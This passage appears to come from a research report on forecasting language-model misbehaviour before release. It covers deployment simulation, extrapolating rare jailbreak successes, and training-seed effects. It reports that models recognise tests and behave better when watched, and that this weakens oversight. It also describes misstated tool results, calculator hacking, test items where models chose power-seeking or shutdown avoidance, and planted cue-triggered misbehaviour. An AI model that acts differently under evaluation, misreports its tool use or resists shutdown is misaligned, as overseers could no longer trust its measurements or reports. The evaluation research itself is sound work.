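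|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 13 | 12 (92%) | 7 (54%) |
| Smaller | 14 | 8 (57%) | 9 (64%) |
| All | 27 | 20 (74%) | 16 (59%) |

The simulation did much better than the challenging prompts on large changes but no better on small ones. The challenging prompts got six large changes wrong, three of which concerned extremism. No model gave an unsafe reply to the extremism prompts, so those prompts couldn't show whether the rate would rise or fall, and the researchers counted that as wrong. On the other ten large changes, the simulation was right nine times and the challenging prompts seven times.

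In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the predicted rates had a correlation of 0.91 with the actual rates on a logarithmic scale, and the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The correlation is weak evidence of accuracy, because some behaviours are a hundred times more common than others and remain so from one model to the next, so almost any sensible forecast will correlate well. For GPT-5.4's 20 behaviours, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast of no change from GPT-5.2, and the median error is about 1.5-fold for both.

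Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would beat this no-change forecast, but their planned test did not support that (*p* = 0.66). The simulation was better for 11 behaviours and worse for nine. The table shows some of its best and worst forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
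| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Stating things that its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that false claims about tools would triple, which a no-change forecast based on the old rate could not have done. It also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they rose. The scoring rule gives common behaviours the most weight, so this success and this failure almost cancelled out. A copying error initially set GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look worse than it was.

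Among behaviours whose rate changed by at least 1.5-fold, the simulation beat the no-change forecast in eight of 11 cases. That advantage is hard to use because, before release, a developer knows only which behaviours are predicted to change, not which ones will. The simulation predicted a change of roughly twofold or more for six of GPT-5.4's behaviours, and for three of them its prediction was closer to the actual rate than the old rate was. A large predicted change is therefore a good reason to investigate a behaviour, but weak evidence about its eventual rate.

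The simulation did better against rates estimated from the challenging prompts, giving the more accurate forecast for six of nine kinds of disallowed content (*p* = 0.047). Williams and colleagues do not count this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in those estimated rates after seeing the outcomes.

They also predicted that no new kind of misalignment would occur in more than about 2.9 of every 100,000 replies. In a sample of 700,000 replies, a behaviour at that rate would appear 20 times on average, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The audit of real conversations with GPT-5.4 found nothing new. This supports the prediction if the audit never misses a behaviour that appears at least ten times, which is a strong assumption. The main evidence for that assumption is that the audit would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the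 first model to do it.

### Where the errors came from

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was also for calculator hacking (passing off a calculation as a web search), which occurred 21 times as often as predicted. Chance can't explain the gap, since 200,000 conversations would contain three or four cases at the predicted rate and about 70 at the actual rate.

A forecast can go wrong because the simulated environment differs from the product or because users' requests have changed. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 was in use and then had it rewrite replies in its own users' conversations. If *F* is the original forecast, *R* is the rate in these rewritten replies and *A* is the actual rate, then

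*A*/*F* = (*A*/*R*) × (*R*/*F*)

*A*/*R* measures the effect of the environment, because *A* and *R* come from the same model and the same traffic. *R*/*F* measures the effect of changed usage, because *R* and *F* come from the same model and environment. The two errors can partly cancel. If the environment cut a behaviour's rate to a third and the old conversations doubled it, the forecast would be two-thirds of the actual rate.

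The simulation environment caused most of the largest forecasting errors. Without that problem, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the simulation ran the model through different software from the real product, and they have since fixed this. A developer can check for such errors before release by simulating the current model on its own conversations. This check may miss problems that appear only when a new model uses its tools differently.

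Changes in usage mattered less here, but the four models were closely related and came out within eight months. The typical behaviour's rate varied more while a single model was in use than between successive models. This suggests forecasting from the most recent conversations, although changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of the variation. OpenAI also replayed conversations to estimate rates for GPT-5.5 before release, and warned in that model's system card that traffic drifts over time.

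Comparing forecasts with later rates does not reveal grading mistakes, because the same graders produce both numbers. Even a low error rate matters when a behaviour is rare. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would add 10 cases per 100,000, more than a quarter of the measured rate of calculator hacking.

### Models that recognise tests

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the measured failure rate can be far too low. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of ordinary conversations but in only 0.1% of those it takes for tests. If it recognises 99% of the tests, the measured rate will be about 0.11%, roughly a ninth of the true rate. If the tests are simulated conversations and it recognises only 5% of them as tests, the measured rate will be about 0.96%.

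OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 judged 5.1% of replayed conversations to be tests, almost the same share as for real conversations. GPT-5.2 usually recognized conventional tests by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request to write a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests involved schoolwork or users trying out the model.

Williams and colleagues also looked for "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone is overseeing or grading the model. It occurred in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of the alignment tests in the two groups. The simulated rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the real one. In a March 2026 post about this kind of reasoning, OpenAI noted that models' awareness of being tested had already influenced the results of alignment tests.

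The metagaming measure and several of the misbehaviour graders depend on what a model writes in its reasoning, and that evidence may be getting weaker. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, mentioned being in a test much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. The AI publication Transformer points out that the true rate may be higher still, because Astra puts less of its reasoning into words than earlier models did.

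### Simulating an agent's tools

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, many of which depend on files or websites that have since changed. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems is unsafe because the model could cause the harm the developer wants to forecast.

Williams and colleagues instead had a language model imitate the tools. They took about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using the coding agent Codex with GPT-5.4, and had GPT-5.5 redo the last turn while a copy of GPT-5.4 supplied the tools' responses. This copy had four aids:

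- the original record, so that it could give the same response to the same call and reproduce the original failures
- the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
- a searchable collection of past tool calls and responses
- read-only access to network services.

Another copy of GPT-5.4 tested the realism of the simulation by comparing a real and a simulated version of each turn and picking the one it judged to be real. It picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

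A simulation can look realistic and still give the wrong failure rate. OpenAI tested the rate more directly by having GPT-5.4 redo its own turns, and reports that the misbehaviour rates matched the real ones, though only just within the margin of error. Using the same method, OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories. The sample included only tasks for which the researchers had the complete code, and other tasks may be harder to simulate.

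### Forecasts from public conversations

Researchers outside OpenAI can't replay its private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. With 100,000 of these conversations, the average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

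Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report more detailed results in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* They tested five OpenAI models and found a correlation of 0.65 between predicted and actual rates, with 95% of forecasts within a factor of about 11. The old conversations even led GPT-5.1 to do calculator hacking at about the rate seen in real use. But for the six behaviours most closely connected with agents, errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. This is to be expected, because two-thirds of the conversations had no more than two user messages and 3% were just a single greeting.

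Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average forecast error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. For concealed uncertainty, which is hard to judge from the reply alone, the forecast error roughly tripled.

Researchers can also use public conversations to compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 flag any misaligned reply. For the 11 models with results from both methods, the ranking almost exactly matched one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that stages artificial scenarios to draw out serious misconduct (rank correlation 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll suggest that Petri's overall scores may largely reflect ordinary failures such as hallucination. If so, ranking well on either method is weak evidence that a model avoids rare and serious misconduct.

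### Extrapolating to rare failures

OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages has a 37% chance of containing no cases, but a service that handles a billion messages a day would still produce 5,000 cases in that time.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for rarer failures. A language model's replies vary at random, so a request that usually gets a refusal may occasionally get a harmful answer. The elicitation probability of a request, *p*, is the probability that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Two requests may both get a refusal in a test even if *p* is one in a hundred for the first and one in a million for the second. By measuring these probabilities, a forecaster can start extrapolating before any failure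 has occurred.

Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability into a score:

*ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*)

The score rises with *p*. They then rely on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns, and the method assumes a pattern called the Gumbel distribution. In that case, the score that only one request in *n* exceeds grows in a straight line with the logarithm of *n*:

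*ψ*(*n*) = *A* + *B* ln *n*

The researchers estimate *A* and *B* from the ten highest scores in the test, extend the line to a larger *n*, and convert the result back into a probability:

*p*(*n*) = exp(−exp(−*ψ*(*n*)))

Each tenfold increase in *n* therefore multiplies −ln *p* by the same factor. Suppose that the highest elicitation probability among 1,000 test requests is 0.1% and the tenth highest is 0.01%. For simplicity, we draw the line through these two points instead of fitting it to all ten. Between one request in 100 and one in 1,000, −ln *p* falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. The forecast then multiplies −ln *p* by 0.75 for each further tenfold increase in *n*.

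| Number of requests (*n*) | −ln *p* | Highest elicitation probability to expect |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (from the test) | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (from the test) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.91 | 5.4% |

Among 100,000 requests, the riskiest one should therefore get a harmful answer about one time in 50. The table also gives the share of requests above a chosen threshold. For example, about one in 100,000 will have an elicitation probability over 2.1%.

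The developer may care most about the chance of at least one harmful reply. If each request gets one reply, this is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *pₙ*)

The chance of at least one failure can be high even if each request is very unlikely to cause one. If each of 100,000 requests has an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, the chance is 63%.

### How well the extrapolation worked

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each one, a language model wrote 100,000 requests designed to get another model to reveal how to make or use the substance. They based each forecast on 100 to 1,000 of these requests and checked it against a much larger set. For comparison, they also fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the test requests, a method that extrapolates from typical requests instead of the riskiest ones. The table shows their average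 errors, converted from a logarithmic scale into factors.

| Forecast | Error when extrapolating from the ten highest scores | Error when extrapolating from all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 47-fold | 235-fold |
| Share of requests above a threshold | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
| Chance of at least one harmful reply | 19-fold | 330-fold |

Forecasts based on the riskiest requests are clearly better, but their average error of 47-fold is still large. Since 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten, some of the others must have been very far off. The method also underestimated that probability only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

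These experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute. In a more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled many replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether each one contained a key piece of information. Their forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with a factor of three for assuming that the highest value seen in testing would remain the highest. The smaller error partly reflects an easier task, since many of the probabilities were large and left less room for a big ratio between forecast and outcome.

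The method also worked for misaligned actions. The researchers varied the standing instructions given to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and measured how likely it was to choose options such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. On questions where no instructions in the test had made the bad option more likely than the good one, the method's forecast of the bad option's highest probability was off by 14 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for the bell curve. The test used only artificial multiple-choice questions.

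### Measuring very small probabilities

To measure an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 by ordinary sampling, a developer would need tens of thousands of replies to a single request. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce this cost by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model. They create it by changing the model's internal activity in a direction associated with harmful replies. They then correct for how much more likely the unsafe version is to write each reply:

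estimate of *p* = (1/*k*) Σᵢ *h*(*xᵢ*) × *P*(*xᵢ*)/*Q*(*xᵢ*)

Here *k* is the number of replies, and *h* is 1 if a reply *x* is harmful and 0 otherwise. *P* and *Q* are the probabilities that the original and unsafe models would write that reply. If 250 of 500 replies are harmful, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely than the unsafe model to write each of those 250, the estimate is ½ × 1/5,000, or one in 10,000. In the experiments, this method used 10 to 20 times fewer replies than ordinary sampling to produce matching estimates.

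A model that rarely gives harmful replies can still give at least one to most harmful requests if each request is repeated enough times. When Llama 3.1 8B always picked the most likely next word, it answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 random replies to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. Qwen2.5-7B also answered 1.6% in the first test but reached only 64% in the second, so a test with one reply per request would have hidden this difference between the models.

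Wording also made a large difference. For Microsoft's Phi-4 model, a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes had an elicitation probability of less than one in a million, but an ordinary rewording raised it to 19%. A forecaster therefore needs to sample different phrasings as well as different topics.

Angell and colleagues estimated the probabilities for 30% of their reworded requests and from these accurately predicted the highest risks in the other 70%. This is much easier than forecasting for a real release, because the second group was only just over twice as large as the first and both contained rewordings of the same questions. The method also requires access to the model's parameters, and they tested it only with single requests to small models that don't use long reasoning.

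*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) estimates the probability that a random prompt will produce behaviour past a chosen threshold, using only the model's replies. The method starts with random prompts, keeps those that produce the worst behaviour, and searches for others that produce behaviour at least as bad. It repeats this until some prompts cross the threshold. If three rounds each keep the worst tenth of prompts and 40% of the final prompts cross the threshold, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.04%.

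Eshra and colleagues needed as few as 200 prompts to estimate how often models produced extremely long answers. But the prompts are strings of tokens picked by a mathematical procedure, not requests from users, so they present the results as a standard for comparing models and not as predictions of how often the behaviour will occur in use.

### When the extrapolation breaks

The forecasts of Jones and colleagues assume that later requests come from the same source as the test requests. This may hold for ordinary use over a short period, but it is less likely to hold for attackers, who can change their approach when it fails.

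The forecast also depends on even riskier requests following the same trend as the ten highest scores. Suppose one request in 50,000 is in a language that the safety training did not cover, and these requests get a harmful answer half the time. A test with 1,000 requests has only a 2% chance of including one. If the test doesn't include one, the line in the earlier example would still give a highest elicitation probability of 2.1% for 100,000 requests, when the true figure would probably be 50%.

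The straight line can also make the forecast too high. As *n* grows, the highest probability it predicts approaches 100%, however safe the model is. This would happen even if no wording could raise the true probability above 5%.

Small errors in the slope matter more the further the forecast extends. In most of these experiments, the largest set had 90,000 requests, while a popular service may receive billions. Extending the example from 1,000 requests to a billion gives a highest elicitation probability of 29%, assuming −ln *p* falls by 25% with each tenfold increase in requests. If it fell by 20% each time, the result would be 16%, and if it fell by 30%, the result would be 44%. Ten scores from one test are too few to distinguish reliably between these slopes. Jones and colleagues suggest adding estimates of uncertainty and continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release,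 so that a developer can correct the line as the number of requests grows.

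## Testing a forecast and knowing its limits

A forecast can miss because the forecaster reasoned badly or because nothing known at the time could have predicted the errors. A fair test measures how large the miss was, and training the same model several times helps show how much of it was avoidable.

### Rules for an honest test

Five rules make it harder to mistake luck or hindsight for skill:

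1. Write the forecast down before looking at the results, including what would count as a miss. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, compared 150 small language models. Before each experiment, they fixed both the prediction and the rule for interpreting the outcome.
2. Freeze the measuring procedure, which includes the test inputs, the grader and the definition of a failure. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, studied how unequally a speech-recognition model treats different groups of speakers. They could have reported any of 30 combinations of grouping and measure, and they chose the main one before seeing any results.
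3. Compare the forecast with a naive baseline, such as the previous model's error rates. For GPT-5.4, a forecast of no change did about as well overall as OpenAI's simulation.
4. Score the ranking and the rates separately.
5. Report the misses. The main result of Ginjala and colleagues was that the random seed affected inequality between ethnic groups more than a design choice did. They also reported that the reverse was true for age and gender.

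Using the same data to pick the worst inputs and to measure their error rates overstates those rates, because some inputs were picked through bad luck. Chang and colleagues avoided this by using half of each model's responses to find the 10% of prompts it failed on most often, and the other half to measure its failure rate on them.

### Scoring probabilities

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. One proper rule is the squared difference that Chen and colleagues used to score their forecasts, with *p* for the forecast probability and *o* for the outcome (1 or 0):

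score = (*p* − *o*)²

If the true probability is *q*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)², which is lowest, and so best, when *p* equals *q*. The absolute difference between *p* and *o* isn't a proper score. If a failure has a 30% chance of occurring, the expected difference is 0.3 + 0.4*p*, so a forecaster would score best by giving the failure a probability of zero.

The squared score is a poor measure of forecasts for rare failures. Suppose one request in 1,000 fails and the forecast is one in 100,000. The expected squared score is only 0.1% worse than if the forecast had matched the true rate. Another proper rule, the logarithmic score, is −ln *p* if the failure occurs and −ln(1 − *p*) if it doesn't, where *p* is the forecast probability of failure. The same forecast's expected logarithmic score is 46% worse than if it had matched the true rate.

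A score means little without a baseline. The share of the baseline's error that a forecast removes is

skill = 1 − score / baseline score

Compared with always forecasting the average rate, Chen and colleagues' method had a skill of about a fifth.

### Scoring a ranking

Suppose a developer tracks 50 dimensions of a model's behaviour, and a forecaster names five that should be among the ten with the most errors. After release, four of the five are. Someone picking at random would expect to get 5 × 10/50, or one, and would get at least four with probability

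[C(10,4) × C(40,1) + C(10,5)] / C(50,5) = 8,652 / 2,118,760 ≈ 0.4%

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Luck is an unlikely explanation, but the forecaster may still have added nothing. If four of the previous model's five worst dimensions are also in the new model's worst ten, copying the old list would have done equally well. The calculation also treats the dimensions as unrelated. If the four correct ones were long prompts, long conversations, large files and many attachments, they might all reflect a single weakness.

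The result does not show how bad the errors are. The tenth-worst dimension might have an error rate barely above average, so the developer would need to score the rates as well.

### Models that differ only in their random seed

Some errors depend on training choices that nobody intends to affect the model's behaviour. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* calls a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but handle other inputs differently. One of its examples is an epidemic forecast.

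Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of *β* − 1/*D*, where *β* is how fast an infected person infects others and *D* is how long the infection lasts. If *β* is 0.3 per day and *D* is 10 days, the growth rate is 0.2 per day. It is also 0.2 if *β* is 0.7 and *D* is 2 days. Both versions fit the early data equally well, so more data from the first weeks wouldn't help us tell which is right. But in the standard model, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first version and about 5% in the second.

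The same thing happens in image classifiers. The researchers trained ResNet-50 on the same pictures 50 times, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary held-out pictures averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on ordinary pictures did not reliably predict its accuracy on pixelated ones.

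The seed can also affect how much a model relies on a spurious feature. The researchers pretrained BERT, an early language model, five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The models all scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the task, but the correlation between each model's gender associations for professions and the actual share of women in those professions ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7. An audit of the training data could have flagged gender as a risk for all 100 models without showing which ones would rely on it most.

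If a spurious feature helps predict the answer in the training data, every well-trained copy of the model should use it. If several features work equally well, the random seed may determine which one a copy uses. A developer who can train two copies with different seeds can compare their errors. Weak spots that appear in both copies are more likely to come from the data than those that appear in only one.

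### Seeds and language models

Chang and colleagues tested how much of this variation carries over to chatbots' safety. They started with models that other researchers had pretrained on 25 different datasets, three times on each. They gave every model the same safety training in two separate runs, changing only the order of the examples, and sampled 20 responses to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. For each prompt, they calculated how often each model failed to refuse, then correlated these rates between pairs of models. Squaring a correlation in the table gives the share of one model's variation across prompts that the other model's rates could predict.

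| What the two models share, besides the safety examples | Correlation | Share of variation predicted |
|---|---|---|
| The pretraining run | 0.984 | 97% |
| The pretraining data, but not the run | 0.811 | 66% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 61% |

Much of the pattern is common to all the models, which tend to refuse the plainest harmful requests and comply with the strongest jailbreaks. Sharing pretraining data adds only about five percentage points of predictability, while sharing the same run adds another 31. Recording the seed would not be enough to reproduce a run's results, because tiny differences in how the hardware carries out the calculations can change the outcome. When the researchers repeated one run with its original seed, the correlation was only 0.844.

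The data matter more for how often a model fails. They account for 49% of the variation in the overall failure rate, compared with 32% for the pretraining run and 19% for the order of the safety examples, though these estimates are very uncertain. Even so, comparing two datasets using one model trained on each ranked them in the wrong order 23% of the time.

Broad weak spots also carry over from one training run to another better than specific ones. On the tenth of prompts that a model handled worst, another model trained on the same data failed 93% as often. But the most effective of 91 jailbreak templates was the same for both models in only 27% of pairs. A developer who pretrains a new model can therefore reuse the old list of risky areas, but should search again for the worst prompts in each.

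Ginjala and colleagues found a similar split between ranking and rates in speech recognition. They fine-tuned Granite-Speech-2B on audiobook recordings with six seeds. Across seeds, the share of words the model got wrong varied by only 0.04 percentage points on held-out audiobooks, but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of volunteer recordings. The seed that did best on audiobooks did worst on Common Voice.

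In a separate set of recordings, Black speakers had the highest error rate at every level of audio compression the researchers tried. A forecaster could have named this group in advance. But the group's error rate varied by 4.68 points across training seeds, while the usual margin of error for a single model spanned only 1.76 points. That margin accounts for the choice of test recordings but not for variation between training runs.

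More training data helped, at least when the data were also more varied. With 460 hours of clear speech, the seed mattered more than compression for 23 of the 30 combinations of grouping and measure. With 960 hours that included harder recordings, it mattered more for only 6.

The side effects of fine-tuning on a dataset can also change in strength when a developer repeats the training. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a small Llama model's harmfulness score was 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the random seed.

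An average over seeds can also mislead. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) found that on some tasks models of the same size fall into two clusters, one that has learned the task and one that hasn't. If half the models score 90% and half score 10%, a forecast of 50% matches the average but is 40 points off for every model.

Larger models may be more predictable. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that copies of larger models become more alike again late in training, while copies of smaller models never do. Copies also agree more reliably on frequent words than on rare ones, so the thinly covered topics that concern forecasters may remain the least predictable. Testing this on a leading model would be expensive. Chang and colleagues used models with at most 1 billion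 parameters and reported that pretraining a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 15,000 hours on one graphics processor.

### Errors that repeat and errors that scatter

Even a finished model can answer the same question differently each time. Statisticians divide its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers vary around that average. Suppose a model writes code that fails a check with probability *q*. If a failure counts as 1 and a pass as 0, the average squared error is *q*, which is the sum of the squared bias, *q*², and the variance, *q*(1 − *q*).

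Three models could each fail 10% of a set of 100 checks in quite different ways:

| How the model fails | Bias² | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| It always fails the same ten checks | 10% | 0% |
| It fails 20 checks half the time and never fails the rest | 5% | 5% |
| It fails every check a tenth of the time | 1% | 9% |

The first model's errors repeat, so a forecaster who has found them can predict each one. The third model's errors are scattered, and no slice has a lift above 1. In the second model, half the error is variance, yet all of it falls in a slice with a lift of 5. So variance makes individual failures unpredictable, but it doesn't prevent a forecaster from finding where failures are common.

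Variation between training runs largely stops being random once the developer has chosen a model to release. The two models that shared a pretraining run in the jailbreak experiment failed on nearly the same prompts. A forecaster could not have identified those prompts from the data, but could find them by testing the finished model.

### How the split changes with the task

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this split in fixed models. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question and calculated

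error-incoherence = total variance / total error

A value of 0 means the model makes the same errors every time, and a value of 1 means its errors are entirely inconsistent. The tests included science questions, software problems and multiple-choice questions about safety, all with a defined right answer. The models, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, were from 2025.

Error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. This could be because harder questions need more reasoning, so the researchers split each question's answers into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half had higher error-incoherence, even though its accuracy was about the same.

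In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. As model size increased, variance made up a smaller share of the remaining error on easy questions. On the hardest questions, its share stayed flat or rose, although that trend was noisy.

Averaging *E* answers reduces the variance to 1/*E* of its original value and leaves the bias unchanged. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this with up to 32 answers from o4-mini. Averaging can also help a developer diagnose an error, since an error that remains after averaging is systematic. It is less useful when an agent takes actions that can't be undone, such as deleting a file.

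### What critics said

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post by RobertM, objects that the measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. A model with tiny variance and even tinier bias would count as highly incoherent despite making almost no errors. The same problem arises with code checks, where variance makes up a share 1 − *q* of the error on each check. Cutting the failure rate *q* from 50% to 10% raises that share from 50% to 90%, even though the variance itself falls from 0.25 to 0.09. For forecasting, the amounts of bias and variance are more useful than variance's share of the error.

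RobertM also argues that the results on model size are mixed, lean towards larger models being more consistent, and don't justify conclusions about superintelligent systems. One of the researchers agreed with some of these points and said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name. In their summary, Hägele and colleagues now call the relation between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent, and the finding about long tasks the most robust. Sohl-Dickstein, the paper's senior researcher, still expects measured trends to predict future systems' errors better than thought experiments do.

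A second post, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, questions the finding about long reasoning. A short argument might support only one or two of a question's options, while a long one could support several. Longer reasoning would then go with more varied answers because of the questions, regardless of the model. This is a good objection to the proposed cause, but the correlation would still help a forecaster. On long tasks, it makes sense to forecast how often a model will fail and to be cautious about predicting which attempts will fail.

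### Behaviour that depends on a cue

A model can also pass every held-out test and still fail consistently in use, if something in the input distinguishes training from use. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built small models that fail this way. They labeled multiple-choice science questions either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", placing the label before each question. The questions under the two labels were identical.

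They first fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B to imitate two characters. "Alice" answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, while "Bob" does the opposite. The resulting model answered as each character about half the time. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, but only on questions labelled A. Accuracy on A rose from 40% to 63%, and accuracy on B fell from 40% to zero. Training on B instead reversed the result.

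The model still had the knowledge to answer the B questions, but training had made it respond as Alice every time. To see why, suppose that the model is a mixture of characters with weights *wᵢ* that add up to 1, and that training changes only these weights. If character *i* earns an average reward of *rᵢ* on the training questions, its underlying score, which sets its weight, changes at the rate

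*wᵢ* × (*rᵢ* − *r̄*)

where *r̄* is the average reward over all characters. With equal weights and rewards of 0.6 for Alice and 0 for Bob, *r̄* is 0.3, so Alice's score rises at a rate of 0.15 and Bob's falls equally fast. Performance on B doesn't appear in the formula, so training does nothing to protect it.

The effect also appeared with more characters. There were 20, each of which answered questions under three of six labels. Training on A, D and F raised accuracy on those labels to about 60%, while accuracy on B, C and E fell to zero.

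In another experiment, the labels were years and the characters stopped answering after 2024, 2025 or 2026. Training on questions labelled 2025 improved performance for that year, and later training on 2026 did the same for 2026. Accuracy on 2027 stayed at zero throughout. A developer who kept retraining on recent requests would have seen each known problem disappear, but the model would still have failed on the next year's requests.

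The researchers got the same pattern with larger models, including a 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma, and with two real question sets in place of the labels. But they planted the behaviour themselves, so the experiments show that such failures are possible but not how common they are. *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper, describes the same construction and results and appears to be an earlier version of this work, so it doesn't count as independent confirmation.

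A somewhat more natural example comes from *Conditional misalignment* (2026), which studied models fine-tuned on data that included insecure code. Even when such code made up only 5% of the data, the models misbehaved when asked to format their answers as Python strings, a format that resembles the training examples. Models with this kind of problem can look well behaved in standard tests that don't resemble the harmful training data, because that resemblance triggers the misbehavior.

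### Why held-out tests miss these failures

The overall error rate after release depends on the share of real requests that have the same cue as the training data. If a developer sets aside some of the training data for testing, every test question has that cue, so the test doesn't measure errors on other requests. In the experiment with Alice and Bob, the test would give an error rate of 37%, but if half of real requests had the other label, the actual rate would be 68.5%. A test with 10,000 questions would have a standard error of only half a percentage point, but it would still estimate the error rate only for requests with the cue.

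The developer could find the failure by changing the label and keeping the question the same, but the hard part is guessing which cue matters. It might be a date, a file format or the name of a tool. Replaying recent conversations covers cues nobody has thought of, as long as they already occur in real use, but it can't cover next year's dates unless someone edits them in.

The table lists the main ways in which each kind of forecast can fail, along with the evidence that would reveal the problem.

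| Basis of the forecast | What defeats it | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of training examples | The model learns a rule, looks facts up or declines to answer | Errors don't follow frequency |
| Correlations in the training data | Several features fit the data equally well | Retrained copies have different weak spots |
| Side effects of fine-tuning data | The effect depends on the training run | It weakens or disappears after retraining |
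| Groups of held-out errors | The group arose by chance | Its lift shrinks on fresh examples |
| Capability profile | The cause is a tendency or an unmeasured ability | The model fails tasks that should be within its abilities |
| Replayed conversations | Tools or usage change | Newer conversations or the real product give different rates |
| Trend in the riskiest requests | The test lacks a whole kind of request | A new request is far riskier than the trend predicts |
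| Held-out tests from the training data | A cue separates training from use | Accuracy changes when only the cue changes |

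## Deciding where to spend red-teaming and human review

Testers and reviewers can check only a small part of what a model will do, and even an imperfect forecast can help a developer decide which part. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model fail. *STAR* (2024) points out that this intent separates red-teaming from ordinary use. The attacker can be a person or a program. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), one language model played the user and tried to draw offensive replies from another. In human review, people read a model's outputs and judge whether each is acceptable. A reviewer who does this while the model is in use may be able to correct a failure before it does harm.

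### Splitting 1,000 tests

Suppose that a developer can afford 1,000 tests of a new assistant, each of which checks one reply, and has this forecast:

| Slice | Share of traffic | Predicted failure rate | Lift | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 90% | 0.1% | 0.2 | 19% |
| Medical questions | 9% | 2% | 4.3 | 38% |
| Spreadsheet tasks | 1% | 20% | 43 | 43% |

The predicted overall failure rate is 0.47%. The best way to split the tests depends on what the developer wants from them.

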